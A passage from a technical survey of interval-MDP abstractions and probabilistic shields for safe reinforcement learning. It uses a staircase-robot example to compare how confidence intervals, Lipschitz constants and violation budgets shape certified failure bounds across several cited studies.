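| Position within the cell only | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Sampling error only, robot at 30 cm | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Both | 0.07% | 10.0% |

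(The error rate per interval is 1.67%, as for the four-state robot.)

More measurements would shrink the sampling error, but even infinitely many would leave an interval from the true probability at 40 cm to the true probability at 20 cm. This remaining width is the discretisation error. Reducing it requires smaller cells or a controller that cancels the differences within a cell.

### Known dynamics with sampled noise

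Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021) cancel those differences completely in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*. They assume that the next state is a known linear function of the current state and the input, plus random noise. The target of each abstract action is the centre of a cell, and the controller solves the linear equation for the input that would lead exactly there without noise. All points in the starting cell then have the same distribution over next states, so only sampling error remains. If the robot could first move to exactly 30 cm, the second row of the table would apply.

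This requires a lot of control over the system. The team's drone has six state variables (three positions and three velocities) but only three inputs, so it can't reach an arbitrary target state in one step. The team therefore treats two time steps as one, which gives six inputs.

The noise can have any distribution, as long as that distribution is the same everywhere and the noise is independent from step to step. The method draws N samples, counts how many land in each cell, and computes an interval from each count with the scenario-based formula. If the certified probability of success is below the required level, it doubles N and repeats the process, starting at 25 samples and going up to 12,800.

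The guarantee is weaker than the team describes, because the confidence level is meant to apply to the final result but the 1% error rate is set for each interval, and the largest drone model has 24 million transitions. Even though the scenario-based formula is stricter than necessary by a factor of N, the number of samples, the error rates still add up to about 19 at 12,800 samples. That sum overstates the problem, because all starting cells with the same target share their intervals. Repeatedly doubling the sample size also gives the bound up to ten chances to pass by luck, so δ should be divided among the rounds as well.

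The last weakness is that a cell no sample has reached gets a probability of exactly zero. The drone model has 9.5 million transitions with 25 samples and 24.0 million with 12,800, so the 25-sample model lacks about 60% of the transitions found with 12,800 samples.

### Unknown dynamics with a known Lipschitz constant

Nazeri and colleagues drop the assumption that the dynamics are known and linear. The next state is still f(x, u) plus independent noise, where x is the state and u the input, but f can be an unknown nonlinear function. The analyst needs to know a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change with x. If two states are a distance d apart, applying the same input to both gives next states at most L × d apart before noise is added.

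With this limit, one sample bounds the results from all nearby starting points. Suppose L is 1.2 and a test shows that, without noise, a certain input takes the robot from 30 cm to 50 cm. From anywhere between 25 and 35 cm, the same input must then take it to between 44 and 56 cm, again without noise.

The method runs such tests on a grid of states and inputs. For each pair of cells, it divides the starting cell into small boxes called voxels and looks for a test that covers each one. Usually the tests can't guarantee that the robot lands inside the target cell, so the method enlarges the target by the smallest factor that lets the tests cover every voxel. If this factor exceeds a limit Λ, the action is not available in the starting cell. The enlarged target replaces the 20 to 40 cm range in the worked example, and the two counts of noise samples give the interval. At run time, the controller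 finds the voxel that contains the robot's state and applies the input from that voxel's best test.

A larger limit Λ permits more actions but makes each one less precise. In the experiments, the extra actions mattered much more than the lost precision. With Λ = 1, which allows no enlargement, the certified probability of success was zero for a pendulum and an oscillator and 0.224 for a parking car. It rose to 0.761 for the pendulum with Λ = 2, 0.471 for the oscillator with Λ = 3, and 0.572 for the car with Λ = 1.5.

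The tests must be free of noise, and the noise must be sampled separately. This is easy in a simulator where the noise can be switched off, but recordings of a physical robot combine the system's response with the noise. The method also needs many tests. For the car, it uses 49 states per cell and 147 inputs per state, or about 11.5 million evaluations of f over 1,600 cells.

Unlike the earlier study, this one divides an overall error rate of 5% by the number of transitions in the model. That count still seems to omit transitions to cells that no sample reached. The oscillator's Gaussian noise could carry it into any of the model's 1,602 states, but the model has only about 26 destinations per action. A simple safeguard is to draw a box around each target before sampling and count everything outside it as failure. If none of 10,000 samples leaves the box, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on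 the probability of leaving it is about 0.17% per step at the same per-transition error rate.

(One printed definition needs correcting before anyone reuses it. It makes a cell a goal state if any of its points is in the goal, although the text rightly calls for underestimating the goal. If the pendulum's 32 cells for the angle span the full circle, the printed rule would accept a range of angles almost twice as wide as the real goal.)

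### Gaussian processes with error bounds

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits a smooth function to noisy data and gives a standard deviation for the fit at every point. It doesn't need a formula for the dynamics. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* and later work use it to learn f, bound the error of the fit, and build the interval MDP from the fit and the error bound.

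The ordinary error bars of a Gaussian process are not enough for this. They assume that f was drawn at random from the fitted family of functions and that the noise is Gaussian. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) makes neither assumption, so it adds a correction. A common form of such a bound is

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ ( B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))) ) × s(x)

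Here m(x) is the fitted value and s(x) its standard deviation. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The information gain γ is the most the data could reveal about f. B limits the complexity of f, measured by its norm in the chosen kernel's function space (the kernel is the formula for how similar f should be at nearby points). With B = 2, R = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound extends 7.3 standard deviations on each side, compared with about two for an ordinary 95% error bar.

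In the example cell, an error of up to 5 cm in the learned dynamics would mean the robot could be anywhere from 15 to 45 cm from the stairs before it slips. If 16 of the 200 slips were longer than 15 cm, the upper end of the interval would rise from 10.0% to 13.8%.

*Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (2022) picks one such error bound for each cell and computes the intervals as if these bounds always held. The intervals therefore don't include the chance that a bound fails, and the user has to add it to δ. The method fits each coordinate of the dynamics separately, so each coordinate adds its own chance of failure. It also uses a sparse Gaussian process, which replaces the full data with a smaller set of points. An error bound for the full fit doesn't automatically apply to the sparse one.

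B is the hardest number to justify. An engineer can often derive a Lipschitz constant from a physical limit such as a top speed or maximum force, but few people have intuition for a norm in a kernel's function space. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) lists other limits: the regression scales poorly with the amount of data, and the method has to overestimate both the set of states reachable from a cell and the largest standard deviation within it. The same abstraction would work with other learning methods if they come with sound error bounds.

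### Estimating the Lipschitz constant as well

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, assume less about the form of the system than any of these methods. The noise doesn't have to be added to f, and it can have very heavy tails, as Cauchy noise does. They estimate the density of the next state given the current one by adding up small Gaussian bumps, one centered on each observed transition. They use the steepest slope of this estimate as the Lipschitz constant, which determines how small the cells must be.

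Their theorem promises that, with high probability, the error in each transition probability shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(3+d))

where n is the number of samples and d the number of state variables. The result requires a smooth density with bounded second and third derivatives, and bumps that narrow at a certain rate as n grows. At this rate, halving the error takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions, 128 times in four and 512 times in six.

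The theorem's guarantee is asymptotic. Its proof drops terms that vanish as n grows, and the leading constant depends on derivatives of the unknown density, so the theorem does not bound the error for a given dataset. The intervals run from the lowest to the highest estimated probability within a cell. They cover variation across the cell but not sampling error, so in the worked example they would correspond to 1% to 5% rather than 0.07% to 10%.

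To calculate the error in the final result, the theorem multiplies the error in a transition probability by the number of cells and the number of steps, which is a factor of 16,000 for 1,600 cells and 10 steps. If the unknown constant were one, getting the final error below one percentage point in two dimensions would take about 10^31 samples. The actual error is probably far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The theorem gives a reason to expect better answers from more data, but a safety claim would still need a finite-sample bound.

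| Method | What the analyst must know | What the analyst samples | Guarantee with finite data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | linear dynamics | noise | yes, if δ covers all intervals |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Lipschitz constant | noiseless dynamics, and noise separately | yes, if the model keeps unseen transitions |
| Gaussian process | kernel, B and R | noisy transitions | yes, if δ includes the error in the fit |
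| Zhang and Soudjani | that the density is smooth | noisy transitions | no |

### What the case studies certified

The case studies concern the probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe region. One minus the certified value is an upper bound on the probability of entering the unsafe region first, but it also includes runs that stay safe and never reach the goal.

| System | Variables | Cells | Transitions | Noise samples | Certified | Simulated | Time |
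|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3,200 | not reported | 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 17 s |
| Same, 10 times the noise variance | 4 | 3,200 | not reported | 1,600 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 25 s |
| Drone in strong turbulence | 6 | 25,515 | 23.7 million | 3,200 | at least 0.75 | above certified | 20 min |
| Parking car | 2 | 1,600 | 452,574 | 10,000 | 0.572 | none | 24 min |
| Pendulum | 2 | 320 | 108,193 | 10,000 | 0.761 | none | 10 min |
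| Oscillator | 2 | 1,600 | 669,727 | 10,000 | 0.471 | none | 55 min |

The first three rows come from Badings and colleagues. The others come from Nazeri and colleagues, who show simulated trajectories but give no success rate. The times for the last three rows are for building the model, and solving it took at most about six seconds.

In the spacecraft example, most of the gap between the certified and simulated probabilities of success came from sampling error. With 25 samples, the controller already succeeded in practically every simulated run, but the certified probability was only 0.44. It rose to 0.81 with 100 samples and 0.95 with 400.

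For comparison, Badings and colleagues used a method from the SReachTools toolbox that plans directly against sampled noise without any margin. It predicted a success rate of 0.88 for the spacecraft and achieved 0.83 in simulation. With the stronger noise, it predicted 0.40 and achieved 0.19. Part of that drop occurs because the method fixes all inputs in advance, while the abstraction's controller reacts to the spacecraft's actual position. The team also built a drone model that used the observed frequencies instead of intervals, and its predictions were again much too optimistic.

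Even in two dimensions, a cautious guarantee can require a lot of data. For the car, the certified probability was 0.016 with 1,000 noise samples and 0.572 with 10,000. Without a simulated success rate, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 43% is real risk, how much is sampling error and how much comes from dividing the state space into cells.

### Why finer cells don't always help

Smaller cells reduce the discretisation error. If the engineers split the cell beside the stairs at 30 cm, a robot in the far half can fall only if it slips more than 30 cm, which happened 5 times, not 10. But the same δ must now be divided among more intervals. If the number of intervals doubles, the upper bound drops from 10.0% to 7.0% for the far half and rises to 10.5% for the near half.

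Smaller cells also leave less data for each estimate. If the engineers count transitions separately for each starting cell, using ten times as many cells leaves each with a tenth of the data. Methods that assume the same noise everywhere can use every sample for every starting cell, but the samples are still spread over more destination cells. Suppose 40 of 200 samples land in one dangerous cell, giving an upper bound of 27.6% on the probability of entering it. If the engineers split it into four cells with ten samples each, each has an upper bound of 10.0%, so the model allows a total probability of 40% of entering one of the four.

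So the number of grid cells and the amount of data have to grow together. A coarse grid is a reasonable start. If more samples hardly shrink the gap between the best and worst case, the cells are too large, and refining them near the failure states will probably help most.

### When an assumption is wrong

A wrong Lipschitz constant or noise model makes the bound invalid, as an incomplete list of transitions does. In the Lipschitz example, a constant of 1.2 put the robot between 44 and 56 cm from the stairs. If the floor slopes near the top step and the right constant is 2, the robot could end up anywhere from 40 to 60 cm away. The analyst would then count only slips over 44 cm, even though any slip over 40 cm can cause a fall.

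Setting the constant too high enlarges the targets and removes some actions, so the bound gets looser but stays valid. The noiseless tests can also reveal a constant that is too low, with no extra sampling. This happens when two nearby states lead to next states further apart than the constant allows. Passing this check doesn't prove that the constant holds between the tested states, but closer tests reduce the possible error because each one covers a smaller neighbourhood. An estimated constant needs extra caution because it may be too low. Zhang and Soudjani average theirs over several rounds of sampling, which reduces the scatter but doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

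Wrong assumptions about the noise do the same kind of harm. If the engineers measure slips in the dry middle of the corridor and the floor by the stairs is wet, slips over 20 cm may happen 15% of the time where the model allows at most 10%. The noise may also persist from one step to the next, which makes two pushes in the same direction more likely than the interval MDP allows. Badings and colleagues generate turbulence with the Dryden model, which describes gusts that last for some time, but their method treats the noise at each step as an independent draw. A simulation that also draws the noise independently can't reveal this problem, so the engineers should check whether recorded noise is correlated over time or differs between places.

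### More dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 40 cells per variable, as for the car, has 1,600 cells in two dimensions, 2.56 million in four and about 4.1 billion in six. Badings and colleagues measured this growth on a heating problem, using 12,800 samples each time. The one-room model, with two variables, had 380 cells and 76,076 transitions, and one round of computation took about 9 seconds. The two-room model, with four variables, had 35,721 cells and 218 million transitions, and a round took 39 minutes.

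The paper keeps the larger model manageable by using 21 values for each room temperature and only 9 for each radiator. Using 21 for all four variables would have produced 194,481 cells. The paper doesn't report how much the coarser radiator grid loosened the bound.

Other techniques reduce the work per cell but don't change how fast the number of cells grows. For the one-room problem, counting samples took about 7 seconds, while StocHy, a tool that requires the exact noise distribution, took 45 minutes to build its abstraction. Replacing the scenario-based interval with a Clopper–Pearson interval raised the car's certified probability from 0.490 to 0.572 with the same samples.

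To slow the growth, Badings and colleagues planned to adapt the grid's cell size to the problem, and Nazeri and colleagues suggest exploiting structure in the dynamics, for example when some variables don't affect others. Neither study measured how much this would help. Nazeri and colleagues write that their method only scales to systems with few state variables, and all their examples have two.

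## From failure bounds to a safe set and a shield

The robust Bellman equation gives every state a worst-case failure probability V(s). Engineers must then use these probabilities to decide which states the system may start in and which actions it may take in each state.

The first list is the safe set, which contains every state with V(s) ≤ r, where r is the risk limit. From each of these states, some policy keeps the failure probability at or below r in every model in the uncertainty set. For the second list, let

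Q(s, a) = max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V(s′)

This is the worst-case failure probability if the system takes action a now and follows the safest policy afterwards. The action passes if Q(s, a) ≤ r. V(s) is the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions, so a state where the system still has to choose an action is in the safe set exactly when at least one action passes.

The table shows Q for the robot, computed from the intervals and worst-case values found earlier.

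| Intervals | Corridor, slow | Corridor, fast | Edge, recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2.9% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.1% | 3.0% | 11.0% |

With a risk limit of 5%, the safe set contains only "corridor" and "done" under both sets of intervals. But the shield blocks fast driving in the corridor if it uses Hoeffding's intervals and allows it if it uses Clopper–Pearson's. The robot, data and confidence level are the same in both cases, so the robot loses its higher speed only because Hoeffding's formula is looser. The edge is outside the safe set under both, and better statistics are unlikely to change that, because even the observed frequencies give a failure probability of 5.2% there.

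The robot can still reach the edge in up to 10% of slow drives, and the 1.1% for slow driving already includes that risk. The safe set contains acceptable starting points, but the system may leave it during a run.

### Sets the system can stay in

Control engineers often use a different kind of set, called an invariant set, which the system can stay inside under a suitable controller. A probabilistic version allows a small probability ε of leaving at each step. A simple algorithm finds the largest such set in an interval MDP:

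1. Start with K, the set of all states except the failure states.
2. For each state in K and each action, compute the highest probability that the next state is outside K. For intervals, this is the smaller of two numbers: the sum of the upper bounds for next states outside K, and one minus the sum of the lower bounds for next states inside K.
3. Remove every state in which this probability exceeds ε for all actions.
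4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round removes nothing.

The algorithm must repeat because removing one state can leave its neighbours with no acceptable action. Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm needs at most |K| + 1 rounds.

From any state in the final set, some action keeps the system inside with probability at least 1−ε, whatever happened before. The probability of staying inside for N steps is therefore at least (1−ε)^N, and the probability of leaving within N steps is at most

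1 − (1 − ε)^N

For the robot, with ε = 5% and the Clopper–Pearson intervals, the first round removes the edge, where recover can end in a fall 10% of the time. The second round removes the corridor, because even slow driving can lead to the edge 10% of the time, and the edge is no longer in K. This leaves only "done". The safe set for r = 5% still contains the corridor because its definition counts only falls as failures, while the definition of the invariant set also counts a visit to the edge.

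With ε = 11%, the corridor and the edge both stay in the set. The bound for ten steps is then 69%, although the worst-case probability of ever falling is only 1.1% when the robot starts in the corridor. The bound is high because it includes the largest permitted risk at every step, even after the robot has finished its job. Value iteration with a horizon of N steps accounts for where the system can actually be, so it never gives a higher figure.

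An invariant set is more useful for a system that never finishes. If a patrolling robot has some risk on every round, its worst-case probability of ever failing is 100%, and the safe set without a horizon is empty. The invariant set still bounds the probability of leaving it at each step by ε. To keep the probability of leaving within 100 steps at or below 5%, ε can be at most about 0.051%. At the error rate used for the staircase robot, the engineers would need to try an action about 9,300 times without a single exit to show that it meets this condition.

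### When no failure is acceptable

With r = 0 and ε = 0, the safe set and the invariant set are both the set of states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure. The sizes of the probabilities no longer matter, so in step 2 the algorithm only has to check whether nature can give a transition out of K a probability above zero.

For the robot, this leaves only "done" in the set. The corridor would also stay if the robot could wait there indefinitely, and the edge would stay if the owner installed a gate across the stairs. Observing no falls from a state isn't enough to keep it in the set, because after 200 tries without a fall the interval still has an upper bound of 2.4%. The analyst therefore needs to know the support.

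A shield restricts an agent, often one that is still learning, to permitted actions. A classical shield allows every action that is certain to keep the system in the set. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two strengths of classical shields: a system that starts in the set never fails, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already certain to avoid failure. A classical shield also needs no memory. However, it blocks any action that could later lead to failure with even a tiny probability, which may be most of the actions.

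### Why checking each action separately can break the limit

For r > 0, a memoryless shield that allows every action with Q(s, a) ≤ r can let the worst-case failure probability exceed r. If the user lowers the robot's limit to 3.3%, fast driving still passes at 3.0% with the Clopper–Pearson intervals, but that figure assumes that the robot drives slowly afterwards. If the robot drifts to the edge and gets back to the corridor, the shield applies the same test and allows fast driving again. The shield also has to allow recover at the edge, because it is the only action there. A robot that always drives fast therefore passes the test on every visit to the corridor, and its worst-case failure probability is 3.7%.

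The excess is small because most of the robot's jobs end after one drive. It can be much larger in a system that makes many risky choices. Suppose another robot has to pass 20 doorways. At each one, a shortcut causes a failure 3% of the time and the long way round never does. Every shortcut passes the test at 3.3%, because the test assumes the robot will take the long way from then on. A robot that takes all 20 shortcuts fails 46% of the time.

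Researchers use memoryless shields because they are simple to compute and store. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen build one from a fixed dataset, for cases where an agent can't try out actions before deployment. They construct an interval MDP, compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, and block every action for which one minus this probability reaches the limit. They say they ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable.

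Their main theorem is that, with probability at least 1−δ, every action the shield allows also meets the limit in the true MDP if the system follows the best policy afterwards. They call a policy safe if it uses only such actions. By that definition, taking all 20 shortcuts is safe at a limit of 3.3%, although it leads to failure 46% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the failure probability of the policy the agent ends up with.

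The shield may still be very useful. Galesloot and colleagues combine it with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that look for a better policy than the one that collected the data and fall back on the old policy where data are scarce. Because the old policy may be dangerous, they first remove the actions the shield blocks and divide their probability equally among the allowed ones. They tested the method on randomly generated MDPs, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded methods consistently earned more reward than the unshielded ones. In Pacman, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

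These experiments measure safety only indirectly, through average reward. In all four environments, only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a negative average shows that the policy sometimes fails. But rewards for success can outweigh the failures, so a policy with a positive average may still violate the limit.

### How far ahead to look

A shield can also miss risk if its horizon is too short. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a memoryless shield that covers only the next h steps, with estimates that improve as the agent learns, in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In one test environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

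With a limit of 5% and a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the dangerous road and failed in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it never failed. If the 40.1% risk were spread evenly over 100 steps, it would exceed 5% after about ten, so most of the danger probably comes near the end of the road. In another environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the failure rate fell gradually from 47.1% with a lookahead of 6 steps to 4.0% with 100. The average reward also fell, from 24.6 to 8.3.

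The lookahead should therefore cover the whole period for which the user wants a guarantee. Even then, a memoryless shield does not account for earlier risks when it checks each step, so the agent can repeatedly take a risk that would be acceptable only once.

### Sets of actions that are safe together

One way to restore the guarantee is to choose the permitted actions so that every way of combining them is safe. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, call such a collection a multi-strategy and look for the one that permits the most actions, counted over all states. For failure probabilities, they need a number x(s) for each state such that x is 1 in failure states, at most r in the starting state, and

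x(s) ≥ max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × x(s′)

for every permitted action a. Huynh and colleagues state their guarantee for policies that assign one action to each state, but the inequality covers random choices and policies with memory too, because it holds for every permitted action at every step.

This can be solved as a mixed-integer linear program with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action. The direct version lists every corner of every uncertainty set, and there can be far too many to list. Huynh and colleagues also give a version based on linear programming duality, whose size grows linearly with the number of transitions. In tests on models with up to hundreds of thousands of states, both versions permitted the same number of actions, many more than a single policy would.

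In their small example, a robot can reach its goal with one fast move or two medium ones, and every probability has the same uncertainty radius, 0.1. If the robot must succeed at least 65% of the time, only the fast move is permitted, because the uncertainty accumulates over the two medium moves. If the radius drops to 0.05 or the requirement to 60%, both options are permitted. As with Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, the width of the intervals alone can determine which moves are permitted.

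(Anyone who implements the version for success probabilities should add a condition that the printed constraints lack. They require x(s) to be at most the worst-case average over next states, and a robot that waits forever satisfies this with x = 1 although it never reaches the goal. The version for failure probabilities doesn't have this problem, because there x is an upper bound and loops can't make it too low.)

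For the staircase robot, a multi-strategy permits both speeds at r = 5%, since even always driving fast keeps the failure probability below the limit. At r = 3.3%, it permits only slow driving, because a fixed list of actions can't restrict fast driving to a single use. This is safe but stricter than necessary, since driving fast once and slowly afterwards has a worst-case failure probability of only 3.0%.

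### Carrying a violation budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add memory to the shield in the form of a violation budget, the failure probability that the agent may still use from the current state onward. The budget y starts at r. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

- v(s′) ≥ V(s′), so that there is always a safe way to continue.
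- max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × v(s′) ≤ y, so that the worst-case average of the next budgets is no higher than the current one.

The agent may also choose randomly between actions, in which case the second condition applies to the average over its choice. A failure state has V = 1, so it requires a budget of 100%. Since the average budget cannot rise from step to step, the probability of reaching a failure state is at most the initial budget, r.

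Suppose the robot starts in the corridor with r = 3.3% and drives fast. It needs no budget for "done", so it can assign everything to the edge:

| State and action | Budget | Assigned to the next states |
|---|---|---|
| corridor, fast | 3.3% | edge 12.0%, done 0% |
| edge, recover | 12.0% | fall 100%, corridor 2.2% |
| corridor again | 2.2% | fast would need 3.0%, slow needs 1.1% |

The first row uses the upper bound of 0.276 for drifting to the edge, because 0.276 × 12.0% is 3.3%. In the second row, the fall contributes 0.100 × 100%, or 10.0 percentage points, of the 12.0%. Dividing the remaining 2.0 points by 0.900 gives 2.2% for the corridor. The shield then prevents the robot from driving fast with probability 100%, but the robot can still choose at random and drive fast with a probability of up to 56%. At 56%, it uses up the rest of the budget.

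A budget can also grow. If the robot drives slowly the first time, drifts to the edge and gets back, its budget can rise to 25.6%, enough to drive fast from then on. The increase is allowed even after a near miss because the limit applies to the failure probability as seen from the start, and at most 10% of slow drives reach the edge. A user who wants a new limit after each recovery has to impose it separately.

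The next table compares three shields for a robot that starts in the corridor and drives fast as often as the shield allows. The percentages are worst-case failure probabilities.

| Risk limit | Memoryless test | Multi-strategy | Violation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | slow only, 1.1% | slow only, 1.1% | fast with probability 47% on the first drive, 2.0% |
| 3.3% | always fast, 3.7% | slow only, 1.1% | fast once, then a random choice, 3.3% |
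| 5% | always fast, 3.7% | always fast, 3.7% | always fast, 3.7% |

### Why the budget has to be assigned in advance

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield for a positive risk limit can be both safe and maximally permissive if it bases its decisions only on the history and the agent's current choice. In a robot version of their example, the robot enters the left or right room with equal probability, and in each room it can take an action that is certain to fail or one that is certain to be safe. The limit is 50%, so a policy that fails in only one of the rooms meets it. To permit both such policies, the shield must allow the failing action in each room, but then it also permits a policy that fails in both rooms and exceeds the limit.

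When the robot is in the left room and about to take the bad action, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room. Allowing the bad action in both rooms breaks the limit, while blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit. A safe shield therefore has to block at least one of these policies, chosen in advance.

The violation budget avoids this problem by requiring more information from the agent. The robot must allocate its 50% budget between the rooms before it knows which one it will enter, for example 100% to the left room and 0% to the right. It can choose either policy, but it has to commit to one.

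Heck and colleagues examine other solutions for exactly known MDPs. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible on every path it didn't take. This is safe, but in their tests it allowed only the same actions as a classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on those paths. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weak. They also build shields step by step from logged histories, allowing another choice only if the whole shield remains safe. Such shields can become quite permissive but may need large logs.

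### The guarantees and their conditions

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning that every policy that follows it meets the risk limit under every choice by nature. They also prove that an agent that has followed the shield so far always has an allowed way to continue. The proof works with any upper bounds on V that pass the single-update check described earlier, as long as the bound for the starting state is at most r. If the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities, the guarantee also holds for the real system, so it has the same confidence level as the intervals.

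The shield can use a simplified state that leaves out details irrelevant to safety, such as which coins Pacman has collected. The simplified model must be finite, and all full states that share a simplified state must have the same labels, available actions and sets of transition probabilities between simplified states.

A second theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole uncertainty set. Let d be the largest difference between the upper bounds used and the exact values of V, and let β be the bound for the starting state, which must now be strictly below r. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where

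ε = d / (d + r − β)

With exact values, d is zero and the shield causes no loss. With the bounds of 1.11% and 11.1% that passed the earlier check, d is 0.11 percentage points, and the loss is at most about 10% of B at r = 3.3%. For discounted rewards of size at most Z per step, the loss is at most 2Zε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor.

This theorem also requires each history of simplified states and actions to correspond to a single full history. Pacman satisfies this condition because the cells he has visited determine which coins are left. The theorem doesn't apply to one of the team's own test environments, where the shield ignores a buffer whose level changes at random. This doesn't affect the soundness guarantee.

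The comparison with the best safe policy for the true MDP also depends on the data. When the reward isn't discounted, the loss grows by up to

2B × ηH / (κ + ηH)

where η is the largest distance between the true probabilities and any others in the uncertainty set, H is an upper bound on the expected time until the run is decided, and κ is how far the safest policy stays below the limit. The true MDP must be finite, and every model in the uncertainty set must have the same possible transitions. For the robot with 200 tries per action, η is about 0.08, H about 2.7 and κ about 0.022, if the observed frequencies are correct. The loss could then be as high as 1.8B, which says almost nothing, since two total rewards can never differ by more than 2B. Bringing it down to 0.1B would take about two million tries per action. The theorem shows that the loss disappears with enough data, but it doesn't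 predict the loss for a dataset of ordinary size.

### Tests on learned models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in three environments with two variants each:

- **Media streaming.** The agent fills a buffer at one of two speeds. In one variant it may use the fast speed at most 50 times, and in the other it must keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below.
- **Grid world.** The agent moves on a 15 by 15 grid and slips 10% of the time. It must avoid bombs, or in the other variant reach a medic within ten steps of hitting one and stay there for another step.
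- **Pacman.** The agent collects coins and avoids a ghost, with or without a 10% chance of moving in the wrong direction.

They built the intervals at 95% confidence, using between 10 and 20,000 simulated samples per state and action. They compared the robust shields with two others, one computed from the observed frequencies as if they were exact and one computed from the true probabilities.

In the tests, the robust shields stayed within the risk limit. The shield based on observed frequencies often exceeded it with small and medium sample sizes, although it frequently earned high rewards. With little data, the robust shields were much safer than required and earned lower rewards. As the sample size increased, their rewards approached those of the shield that used the true model.

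These tests are too small to confirm the guarantee on their own. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, with results averaged over three random seeds. The medic variant allows a failure probability of 1%, but a policy that failed 3% of the time would still have about a one in four chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure. In four of the six environments, the limit was 50%, far higher than most users would accept for a safety claim. The first media-streaming variant also tests little of the statistics, because the agent's own choices fully determine how often it uses the fast speed.

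The program is also more restrictive than the theorem. Searching over all budget assignments would be complicated, so the program adds the same margin to V for every next state, capped at 100%, using the largest margin the current budget allows. For the robot at r = 3.3%, this gives part of the budget to "done", where it has no use. After one fast drive and a return from the edge, only 1.4% is left instead of 2.2%, and the robot can drive fast with a probability of at most 15% rather than 56%. In the example with two rooms, each room gets 50%, so the program rejects both policies that take a bad action with certainty in one room. The limit still holds, but the guarantee of near-optimal reward doesn't automatically apply to this rule.

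### Handing control to a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shielding method for continuous systems that does not divide the state space into cells. The method needs an invariant set and a simple backup controller that can keep the system inside it. A learned policy may take the system out of this set as long as the backup controller can bring it back.

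At each step, the shield uses a Gaussian process to predict what would happen if the learned policy acted once and the backup controller then took over for up to N steps. If the predicted probability of returning to the invariant set without violating a constraint is at least 1−ε_t, the shield lets the learned policy act. Otherwise the backup controller takes over immediately. The tolerances ε_t add up over the run, so a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step. For an unlimited run, the tolerances can shrink over time so that their sum stays finite.

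This sum serves a similar purpose to a violation budget, but the schedule is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on how much risk the agent has taken. The shield only has to predict N steps from the current state, rather than solve a model for the whole state space. Goodall and Belardinelli report no constraint violations in experiments on continuous control tasks.

The guarantee depends on inputs that an interval MDP would help to compute. The engineers must already have the backup controller and its invariant set, even though the dynamics are unknown. The controller must keep the system in that set under every possible disturbance and measurement error. The assumed measurement errors are Gaussian and have no upper limit, so strictly speaking, the set is invariant only if no measurement error, however large, can make the controller push the system out. The predictions must also be well calibrated,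 which the usual error bars of a Gaussian process don't ensure.

### When no action passes

If the starting state is outside the safe set, no shield can certify the limit. With Hoeffding's intervals and r = 2%, even slow driving has a failure bound of 2.9%, which is over the limit. The engineers can tighten the intervals, collect more data, shorten the horizon, change the system or ask the user to accept a higher limit. They shouldn't run the system under a "closest possible" shield and still claim that it meets the original limit.

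A memoryless shield can also run out of permitted actions after a safe start. At r = 5%, the robot's only action at the edge fails the test because its worst-case failure probability is 11.0%. Galesloot and colleagues assume in their theorem that every state has an action that passes. When none does, their program allows the action closest to the limit and any others within a small margin κ of it. Brorholt and colleagues use the same rule. In their aircraft environment, the shield relied on this fallback most of the time, and the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes despite a limit of 5%. A wide margin adds risk in states where no action passes, so setting κ to zero is safest.

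With a violation budget, this situation doesn't arise as long as the run began within the limit and the system stays within the model. A robot that reaches the edge always has a budget of at least 11.0%, which is enough to take the recover action. If the agent proposes a mixture of actions that would exceed the budget, the shield replaces it with a precomputed safe choice.

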